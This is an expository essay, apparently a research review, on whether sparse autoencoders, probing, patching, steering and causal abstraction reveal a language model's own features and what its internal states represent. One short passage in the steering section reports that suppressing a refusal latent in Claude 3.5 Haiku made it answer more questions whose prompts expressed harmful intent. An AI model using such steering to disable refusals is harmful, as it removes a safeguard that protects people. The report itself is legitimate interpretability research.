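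Different layers may also read the same vector differently. This is likely in language models, because the residual stream carries what one layer writes to many later ones. Suppose that one group of neurons detects cats from the positive part of h = f1 − f2 and cars from the negative part. Another group adds the two parts together, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two things is present and 0 otherwise. For a photograph with both, h is 0, so the first group wrongly detects neither, but the second group's output of 0 is correct.

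We could avoid the conflict by treating everything after h as one decoder. That picks out a single function from h to the network's output, but not a list of features. As Shi and colleagues note, a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. It seems better to accept that h has one content for the first group and another for the second, like the roundworm's signal. The number of features a layer stores then also depends on which layers read it.

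Naming the reader still doesn't settle the content. The neuron that takes the positive part of h has the value 1 exactly when there is a cat and no car. If it represents "cat", it misses 1 in 20 photographs of cats. Redescribing its content as "cat without a car" removes these errors, just as longer disjunctions did. The choice between these two contents has to depend on what the network does with the neuron's output.

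## Do sparse autoencoders recover a network's own features?

Researchers have to use recorded activations to estimate which features unit 55's layer stores and along which directions. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to do this. If they found the network's own features, they could show whether unit 55 contributes to one direction for cats and another for cars, or to a single direction for both.

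### How the method works

Researchers run a trained network on many inputs and record one layer's activation vector for each. They then train a separate network to rebuild those vectors in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. For most latents the result is zero. The decoder then adds up one direction per latent, in proportion to these numbers, plus a constant vector b:

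x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The directions d₁ to dₘ make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these weights and constants to reduce the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + fₘ|dₘ|),

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active at a time. Without the lengths in the penalty, training could lower it for nothing by making the activations small and the directions long.

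The decoder's sum has the same form as the model h = Wf, except that both the directions and the values are unknown. Researchers hope that each dᵢ will lie along one of the network's feature directions. The loss depends only on how well and how sparsely the latents reconstruct the activations, not on how later layers use those activations.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argued that its typical latent was interpretable, and that several latents were specific causal units that didn't correspond to any neuron. They took no position on whether models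 are really composed of features or features are a convenient description, but they thought that finding similar latents in different models favoured the first view.

*Towards Monosemanticity* deliberately uses a weak method, the sparse autoencoder, because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself can't access. The autoencoder's encoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should have a similar ability to recover features. This is close to the earlier proposal to count only the decoders in the network itself, though the encoder is still a substitute for those decoders.

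Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, and found that single neurons could be polysemantic anyway. Suppose that four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next word, and that the network has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A and otherwise has to guess among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for both A and B. Such a neuron is also one of the clearest cases for disjunctive content ("A or B"), because the network makes the same prediction whichever of the two activated it.

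Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on residual stream activations from the middle of the model. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

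In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary were inactive, as were 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left roughly 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million latents active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations. They also used latents to steer the model's behaviour, which is a different kind of evidence from reconstruction.

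### When theory guarantees recovery

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe what would have to be true for researchers to recover a network's features. The journal version is *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026). Their argument has three steps:

1. The activations are a linear function of the variables behind the data, such as whether a picture contains an elephant. Reizinger and colleagues proved this in 2024 for networks that reach the lowest possible classification loss on data generated in a certain way.
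2. At most K of the N variables are active at once, so compressed sensing can recover their values from about K log(N/K) dimensions.
3. Since nobody knows the true variables, researchers check the result by measuring how interpretable it is. This assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

The theorem behind the first step assumes the layer has as many dimensions as there are variables, so it doesn't cover superposition, the case sparse autoencoders are meant for. The second step assumes one already knows the directions. Learning them as well is harder, and the search can get stuck at solutions that no small change improves. The third step would fail for an unnamed property, which the network might use but people would find hard to interpret.

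Even if all the assumptions hold, a sparse autoencoder may recover features imperfectly. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof by O'Neill and colleagues that its one-step encoder can't match the best possible recovery. A more complex encoder recovers more, but it also brings back the worry that it might find features the network can't read. If a sparse autoencoder misses a feature only because its encoder is too simple, the next layer may miss that feature too.

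A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may fail to match a network's features for two broad reasons. The autoencoder may have missed features or stopped at a poor solution, in which case more data or a better design should help. Or its loss may reward a division into features that the network doesn't use. Better training would then not remove the mismatch, and could make it worse.

### One latent for a red circle, or two?

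*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second possibility with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe a red circle with two latents, while a dictionary with nine, one for each coloured shape, can describe it with one.

Suppose the network has six perpendicular feature directions of length 1 and represents a red circle by adding the directions for red and circle. By Pythagoras, the resulting vector has length √(1² + 1²) = √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries can rebuild it exactly, but their penalties differ.

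| Dictionary | Latents | Active for a red circle | Penalty (in units of λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | "red" at 1 and "circle" at 1 | 2 |
| Coloured shapes | 9 | "red circle" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty therefore favours the merged latent. It would do so for any two features that occur together and point in different directions, because the length of the sum of two vectors is then less than the sum of their lengths. Methods that limit the number of active latents also favour merging, because it replaces two active latents with one.

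Suppose a second network has a separate neuron for each coloured shape, like the first of Thorpe's codes. Its nine activation vectors are all perpendicular, so six latents can't rebuild them, and nine is the correct number. When enough latents are available, the method uses nine of them for both networks, although the first network has only six features.

Other data could distinguish the two dictionaries. If some pictures showed a patch of red with no shape, the dictionary of six could represent them with its existing latent for red, but the dictionary of nine would need a new latent. If red triangles were missing from the training data, only the dictionary of six could reconstruct one that appeared later. However, the penalty doesn't reward this ability.

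The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, there are 40 simple features and 400 combinations. A dictionary of 100 latents could hold the 40 simple features and 60 of the most common combinations. It would then contain both "red" and "red circle", in a mixture that reflects the number of latents and the training data as well as the network.

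### Larger dictionaries contain compounds

Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. The original autoencoder was trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and had 49,152 latents. The second, which they call a meta-SAE, had 2,304 latents and described each original direction with about four of them. For example, it described a latent for Albert Einstein with latents for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

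They tested the descriptions by asking a language model to pick the latent that matched each one from five options. It succeeded for 73 per cent of a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The units of the meta-SAE also resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Both results suggest that the latents of a large dictionary are often compounds of simpler ones, as expected from the example of the red circle.

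I don't think this result shows that the simpler units are the network's own features. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it described, which included the Einstein latent's. Some of the rest may be specific to Einstein, much as the pattern for coffee in a cup includes something that belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so the same objective shaped its units. But the result is good evidence against treating each latent of a large dictionary as a basic unit.

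### Latents that go quiet where they should fire

Merging also creates misleading gaps in when latents activate. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features where one implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder could represent the word with two active latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But it gets a lower sparsity penalty if the latent for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction and the more general latent stays inactive for this word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

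"A is for Absorption" first demonstrated feature absorption in a small experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly. In a second version of the data, the second feature occurred only when the first did. The first latent then fired only when the first feature was present without the second, and the second latent's direction combined both features. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

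Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it didn't fire for "short", and latent 1085 fired instead. To check what the model used, they had trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that detects the first letter. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. (A cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

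Switching off latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, switching off the rest made little difference. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to stand for this property was inactive.

If we redescribed the content of latent 6510 as "starts with S but is not 'short'", its failure to activate on "short" would no longer count as an error. The same kind of redescription removed the cat-and-car neuron's errors. Here, however, there is evidence against the longer description. The model uses the same direction for "short" as for other words that start with S, so the exception belongs to the latent and not to the network's own feature.

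Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had published. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature implies another. Their results are the best evidence that the method imposes its own scheme, because the latents did not match an independent measure of the feature, and the mismatch grew as the dictionaries became larger and sparser.

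They treat feature splitting as less of a problem. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, such as one for words with a lower-case "l" and another for words with a capital "L". Each narrower latent still has a clear meaning, and either division may suit some purpose. But if the network has a single direction for both, the split also comes from the method.

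Small dictionaries can merge features for a different reason. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) considers dictionaries with too few latents for all the features. Suppose that photographs contain cats, sofas and lamps, but there are only two latents. One option is a latent for cats and one for lamps, with sofas left out. Another is a latent for lamps and one for a cat and a sofa together. The second option reconstructs the activations better if more than half the photographs of cats also show a sofa, because including the sofa is then correct more often than not.

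The result assumes perpendicular directions and features that are either present or absent, so it doesn't predict exactly when a real dictionary will merge features. But it shows that mixed latents can be the best solution the loss allows, and that a better training procedure would then produce them more reliably. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that avoiding them would require changing the data or accepting more active latents or a larger error. The result also shows that latents can themselves be polysemantic, since the autoencoder can create a "cat and sofa" latent even if the network stores cats and sofas along separate directions.

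### Missing features

Other failures are easier to attribute to imperfections in the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 to a dictionary of 768 for the same layer of GPT-2. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary, as was true of 657 latents. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed something in the activations, and increasing its size helped.

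Artificial data allow a stricter test because the researchers know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four types of autoencoder on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

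These types keep their latents sparse in different ways, and each way involves an assumption about features:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for every input, as if each input contained the same number of features.
- BatchTopK fixes the number only on average over a batch of inputs.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets it to zero below that threshold.
- Matryoshka arranges the latents in a hierarchy.

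The older type of autoencoder, with a ReLU and the penalty above, gives latents values that are too low. To rebuild a value of 1 along a single direction of length 1, it minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. Latents also usually can't be negative, so if a network used the earlier unit h = f₁ − f₂ as a single quantity, "cats minus cars", an autoencoder would need one latent for the positive values and another for the negative ones.

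In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, yet their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. A sparse autoencoder can therefore give a fairly good reconstruction even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

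In the second version, some features occurred in about 6 per cent of inputs and others in only 3 in a million, which is more like real text. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

The test was hard. With 20 of 3,200 features active, K log(N/K) is about 101, so a layer of 100 dimensions is near the limit for recovery even when the directions are known. But TopK succeeded when all features were equally common, so those data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other three types of autoencoder were themselves at fault for failing on them. The missing rare features are harder to classify, because representing a feature that occurs 3 times in a million barely reduces a loss averaged over inputs.

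### Different seeds, different latents

If sparse autoencoders found the network's own features, two that differ only in their random starting weights should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents of one with those of the other to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

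Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. At least some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

The partial overlap between dictionaries could mean that each contains a different sample of a larger set of real features. If every feature were equally easy to find and two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent of them, the full set would contain about 32,768/0.42, or 78,000 features. Each other dictionary would miss any given feature with probability 0.58, so eight others would all miss it with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's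 latents appeared in none of the other eight, far more than this calculation predicts.

Dictionaries could be sampling a fixed set of features only if features differ greatly in how easy they are to find, with some appearing every time and a very large number appearing rarely. That is possible, because the rarest latents were also the least likely to recur. But larger dictionaries agreed less with one another, and if the set were fixed, they should agree more as they grow to cover it. This is some evidence that the method can divide the same activations in many roughly equivalent ways, and that the starting weights determine which one it finds.

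Other results favour the explanation that the tool is imperfect. Agreement was higher with longer training and with the older design, which uses a ReLU and a penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this design with fewer latents found that over 90 per cent were shared. Because agreement varies with the design, it is hard to treat any single percentage as the share of latents that are real.

Agreement between autoencoders also wouldn't be enough to show that a latent is one of the network's own features. All the autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and two dictionaries trained with the same penalty may well merge red and circle into the same latent. Agreement shows that a latent doesn't depend on the starting weights, but the latent could still depend on the penalty.

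### Good scores for random networks and random directions

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to compare its latents with, so they rely on indirect scores. For one common score, a language model describes each latent based on text that activates it, then tries to use the description to recognise other text that activates the latent.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared this score for autoencoders trained on Pythia models and on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and the researchers scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For the larger models, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained networks. Scores were near chance for a control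 in which each occurrence of a token produced new random noise.

One possible explanation is that even in a random network, the same word produces a similar activation vector each time, so a latent can learn to detect that word. A description such as "fires for the word 'short'" is then easy to write and check. Latents in random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few different tokens, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. An earlier study of chess-playing models also found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

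The results show that a good description of a latent isn't evidence that the network learned the feature, though autoencoders may still find something real in trained networks. On theories that base content on selection, a latent in a random network represents nothing, even if it reliably responds to "short".

Korznikov and colleagues asked a similar question about the directions. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they trained autoencoders in which one component was random and could not change, or could change only a little. In one version the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another they could move, but only while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third version it was the encoder's weights that stayed random. The scores were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

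| Measure | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How precisely single latents match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precision of edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second version still leaves considerable room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Even when the decoder is random, the encoder can still learn, and it determines when a latent fires. A latent may therefore detect a real property of the text even though its direction in the dictionary is arbitrary.

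The scores mostly test whether a latent responds to something that people can name. They are much weaker evidence of whether the network uses that latent's direction, or any single direction, to represent it. Shi and colleagues observe that the network need not use a feature that people can describe well. The constrained autoencoders therefore reveal a weakness in the evidence for sparse autoencoders, but they don't show whether the fully trained ones recover the network's own features.

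### How monosemantic are the latents?

Latents are usually more specialised than neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the two in Gemma 2 2B on text labelled by category, such as part of speech or news topic. They found the 80 most active units for each category and measured how much these sets overlapped. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the model's neurons, about 18 per cent for a dictionary with some 16,000 latents, and lower still for one with about 65,000.

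They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a unit's activation level separates the categories. A unit that fires for both nouns and verbs can still separate them if it fires much more strongly for one.

| Text | Model's own units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Encyclopedia entries in 14 classes | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

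These improvements are real, but sparsity itself may account for part of them. The measure gives the highest score to any unit that fires for only one category, and a unit that seldom fires may do this by chance. A merged latent for "red circle" would also score well, because it separates red circles from everything else better than a latent for "red" would. The measure therefore shows that latents are selective, as the network's own features might also be, but it can't distinguish simple features from compound ones.

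Mencattini and colleagues doubt that any of the usual scores measures polysemanticity. They prove that requiring an autoencoder to use fewer active latents and reconstruct more accurately never lowers the minimum polysemanticity it can reach. They then took pairs of published autoencoders in which one was at least as sparse and at least as accurate as the other, and checked whether each score ranked that one as at least as polysemantic. The score based on written descriptions failed in 89 per cent of pairs in one set of autoencoders, where a random score would fail in half. The best score failed in 35 per cent.

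This test is only suggestive, because the proof concerns the best possible autoencoder at each setting, and the published ones may all fall short of it. Still, if the scores were good measures, we would expect at least one to follow the predicted order clearly.

Words with two meanings show why it is hard to define a measure of polysemanticity. Suppose a latent fires on "bat" in stories about caves and in reports of baseball games. A researcher who sorts text by topic would call it polysemantic, because it responds to both animals and sports equipment. But the latent may represent the word itself, in which case it has one content and makes no mistakes.

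One could tell these interpretations apart by testing the latent on other words. If it also fires for "owl" and "racket", it is responding to two kinds of thing. If it fires only for "bat", and other latents distinguish the animal from the equipment, it more likely represents the word. Results for random networks make the second interpretation plausible for many latents, since even an untrained network can produce a separate pattern for each word.

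## Does the use a network makes of a direction fix its content?

A latent may fire for a property that people can name even if the network does not use the latent's direction. Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activations along it and observing the effect on later layers and the output. These experiments bear on content because, according to consumer-based theories such as Millikan's, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

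### Use without success

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that relates to the feature and survives small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because a traveller's behaviour towards ink doesn't depend on the map.

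Shea ties content to success, but Yetman doesn't. A traveller who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. If Yetman is right, two users can do opposite things with the same content, so we can't tell what a vehicle represents from its effects alone. We also need to know the procedure that turns the vehicle into behaviour.

### Six strengths of claim

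Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, according to the evidence each one needs.

| Level | Claim | Example for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the layer | A program that sees the activations guesses "cat" better than chance |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature within a stated error | A weighted sum of activations gives the right value |
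| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction | They know which direction the layer adds for a cat |
| 4. Substitution | Later layers behave the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | The labels stay the same |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing "cat" lowers the score for the label "cat" |
| 6. Faithful explanation | The account predicts the results of tests it wasn't fitted to | It predicts the labels for unusual photographs after an intervention |

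The levels don't strictly build on one another. For instance, a reconstruction can preserve the network's behaviour even if its directions aren't the network's own. At every level, researchers also start with a candidate feature, and they can test "cat or car" in the same way as "cat". A good result therefore supports one content only if rival candidates do worse.

### Probing shows what is there

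A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and showed that activations contain information about syntax, meaning and sentence length. A successful probe supports a claim at the first level, or at the second if the researchers specified the type of probe and the permitted error.

Such a result can arise even in an untrained network. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of a model trained on chess games. Probes on a copy of the model with random weights could still predict whether a player was allowed to castle, with a score of 0.89 out of 1. The right to castle correlates with the number of moves played and with the form of the game's transcript, and even a random network's activations retain some information about both.

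### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or replacing it with an average value or its value on another input. If the behaviour changes, the component mattered on that input. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that the component did not matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a finding that some parts of a language model stay inactive until researchers ablate another part, and then take over its function.

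Ablation has also shown that the size of a signal is a poor guide to how much a network uses it. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder had 593 latents in a group around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the output as well as later activations had two latents in the same group.

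A small part of a concept's vector can affect a model's output more than the rest of the vector does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a language model's vector for a concept into a part built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and a remainder. The first part held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they replaced it with the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, it appeared there in 5 per cent.

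Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activation from that sentence, then insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

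Researchers can also patch a single direction. If **v** is a direction of length 1, **h** the activation vector they want to change and **s** the vector from the other input, the patched vector is

**h** + (**v**·**s** − **v**·**h**)**v**.

Everything perpendicular to **v** stays the same. This test of whether a direction carries a feature can succeed for the wrong reason, although it looks ideal.

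### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the network copies its input through the third unit alone.

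Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch splits the difference of 4 in the first unit between the first two units. This raises the second unit to 2, which adds 4 to the output. The network then gives the output it would give for an input of 5, although the patch changed that output through a unit that is always zero when the network runs normally.

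Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence named two people and then had one give something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. If Mary and John visit a shop and John gives away milk, the answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name. They searched a layer of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The weights after these neurons compress their activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later.

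| Patch | Average reduction in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect later layers | 13.5% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The residual-stream direction without the part that can't affect later layers | 127.5% |

A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. The direction in the neuron layer lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the ineffective part, as expected from the illusion. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and other experiments gave evidence that the model normally uses it.

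Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about distributed representations. A layer's activations vary with its inputs, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the dimensions that later weights cancel. They also apply the removal test to the three-unit network. Part of the third unit's direction has no effect on the output either, and when they remove that part, patching from 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that everyone agrees is sound fails the test.

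That figure assumes we leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. For the illusory direction, the rescaled test also gives 5 and the unscaled test gives 2.6, so neither version picks out the sound direction. The test is uninformative in this network because the output depends on only one direction, and what remains of any other direction must lie along it. GPT-2's layer has up to 768 effective dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions there.

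Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the neuron layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they take as a failure to find any structure. The reduction in preference can be misleading, since a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, so one component's partial effect can be important.

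The two groups mostly agree about what happens inside the network. The patch creates a combination of activations that normal inputs don't produce, and later layers respond to it. This shows how later layers could use the direction, but it doesn't show that they do. On a theory that bases content on past success, a pathway that never contributed to success gives the direction no content.

### Steering

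Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, or holding a latent at a chosen value, while the model runs. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model described itself as the bridge. The latent's direction clearly had effects connected with the bridge, but a value that high never occurs in normal processing. Shi and colleagues also point out that Templeton's team tuned the strengths by hand and selected successful examples.

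Systematic comparisons have been less favourable to steering. Wu also led a 2025 benchmark in which a language model judged whether steered text was fluent, followed the instruction and contained the concept. The benchmark combined the three marks into a score from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, steering along the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with autoencoder latents scored 0.165. For every method, stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well.

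The low score for latents came partly from their labels, since a wrong label can make a usable latent seem ineffective. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions, steering came close to a method that retrains part of the model, though it remained worse than prompting.

A latent can also respond to the right concept and still be a poor means of changing it. Cassano and colleagues (2026) tested methods that remove a concept from generated images by multiplying its latents by a negative number. Visible defects appeared in 43 to 61 per cent of the images, compared with 1 or 2 per cent from the unmodified generators. When they used one method's latents only to locate the concept and replaced the affected patches, the rate fell from 57 to 16 per cent.

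Some single latents have large and useful effects. In a November 2025 report, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48 per cent of them when the prompt also expressed a harmful intention. Steering against one latent for refusal raised this to 93 per cent. The report didn't test broadly for side effects, so the latent may do more than control refusal.

### Tracing circuits through latents

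To support a claim at the sixth level, researchers need an account of how features interact. Marks and colleagues (2025) built such accounts, called circuits, from autoencoder latents and estimated how much each latent affected a task. They tested one on a classifier meant to identify people's professions. It had learned to rely on gender because gender and profession always went together in its training data. A person read the descriptions of 67 latents in the circuit and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24 to 76 per cent, while switching off the same number of random latents changed nothing. In this case, the descriptions were a good guide to what the classifier did with the latents.

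Such circuits leave out much of the computation. When Marks and colleagues removed the part of the residual-stream activations that the latents failed to reconstruct, the model's performance collapsed. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the neuron layers of an 18-layer model with latents that approximate what those layers compute, and 39 per cent of the influence they traced from input to output passed through the part of the computation that the latents did not capture.

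A report from May 2026 bears more directly on use and content. It grouped latents that fired on similar text but had different effects, and asked a language model which one would steer a prompt in a given way. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.457 when given examples of the text that activated each latent, and 0.381 when also given information about the later latents each one connects to. The improvement is modest and comes from only ten groups, but it is evidence that latents with nearly the same triggers can have different uses that the triggers alone don't reveal.

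### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction is a more general way to test an explanation. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables, such as "there is a cat", and look for a map from the network's activations to these variables. They then patch the parts of the activations that correspond to a variable and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The map usually has to be linear. For example, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that in a network that determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, no sets of neurons matched the expected variables, but rotating the activations revealed them.

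Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complex as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer gives each input a different activation vector.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
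- The network has enough neurons in the right order to line up with the steps of the algorithm.

Roughly, the map can compute the network's input from a layer's activations, carry out the algorithm's step itself, and produce an activation vector from which the later layers will give the required output. The map therefore performs the computation attributed to the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With a complex map, an algorithm for the name task perfectly matched language models with random weights on held-out sentences. It also matched trained models too small to have learned the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the larger model that the researchers followed through training, and only once that model was fully trained. So matching a model on new sentences of the same kind is not enough to show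 that it uses the algorithm, but a match with a simple map is much better evidence.

Allowing only linear maps can also miss features that the network is able to detect. A unit whose activation is "cats minus cars" gives the next layer's ReLU neurons nearly everything they need to detect both, but no linear map can assign "cat" and "car" to separate parts of a single dimension. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Counting only what the network's later layers can extract seems the best available restriction, since it gives the map no abilities that the network lacks.

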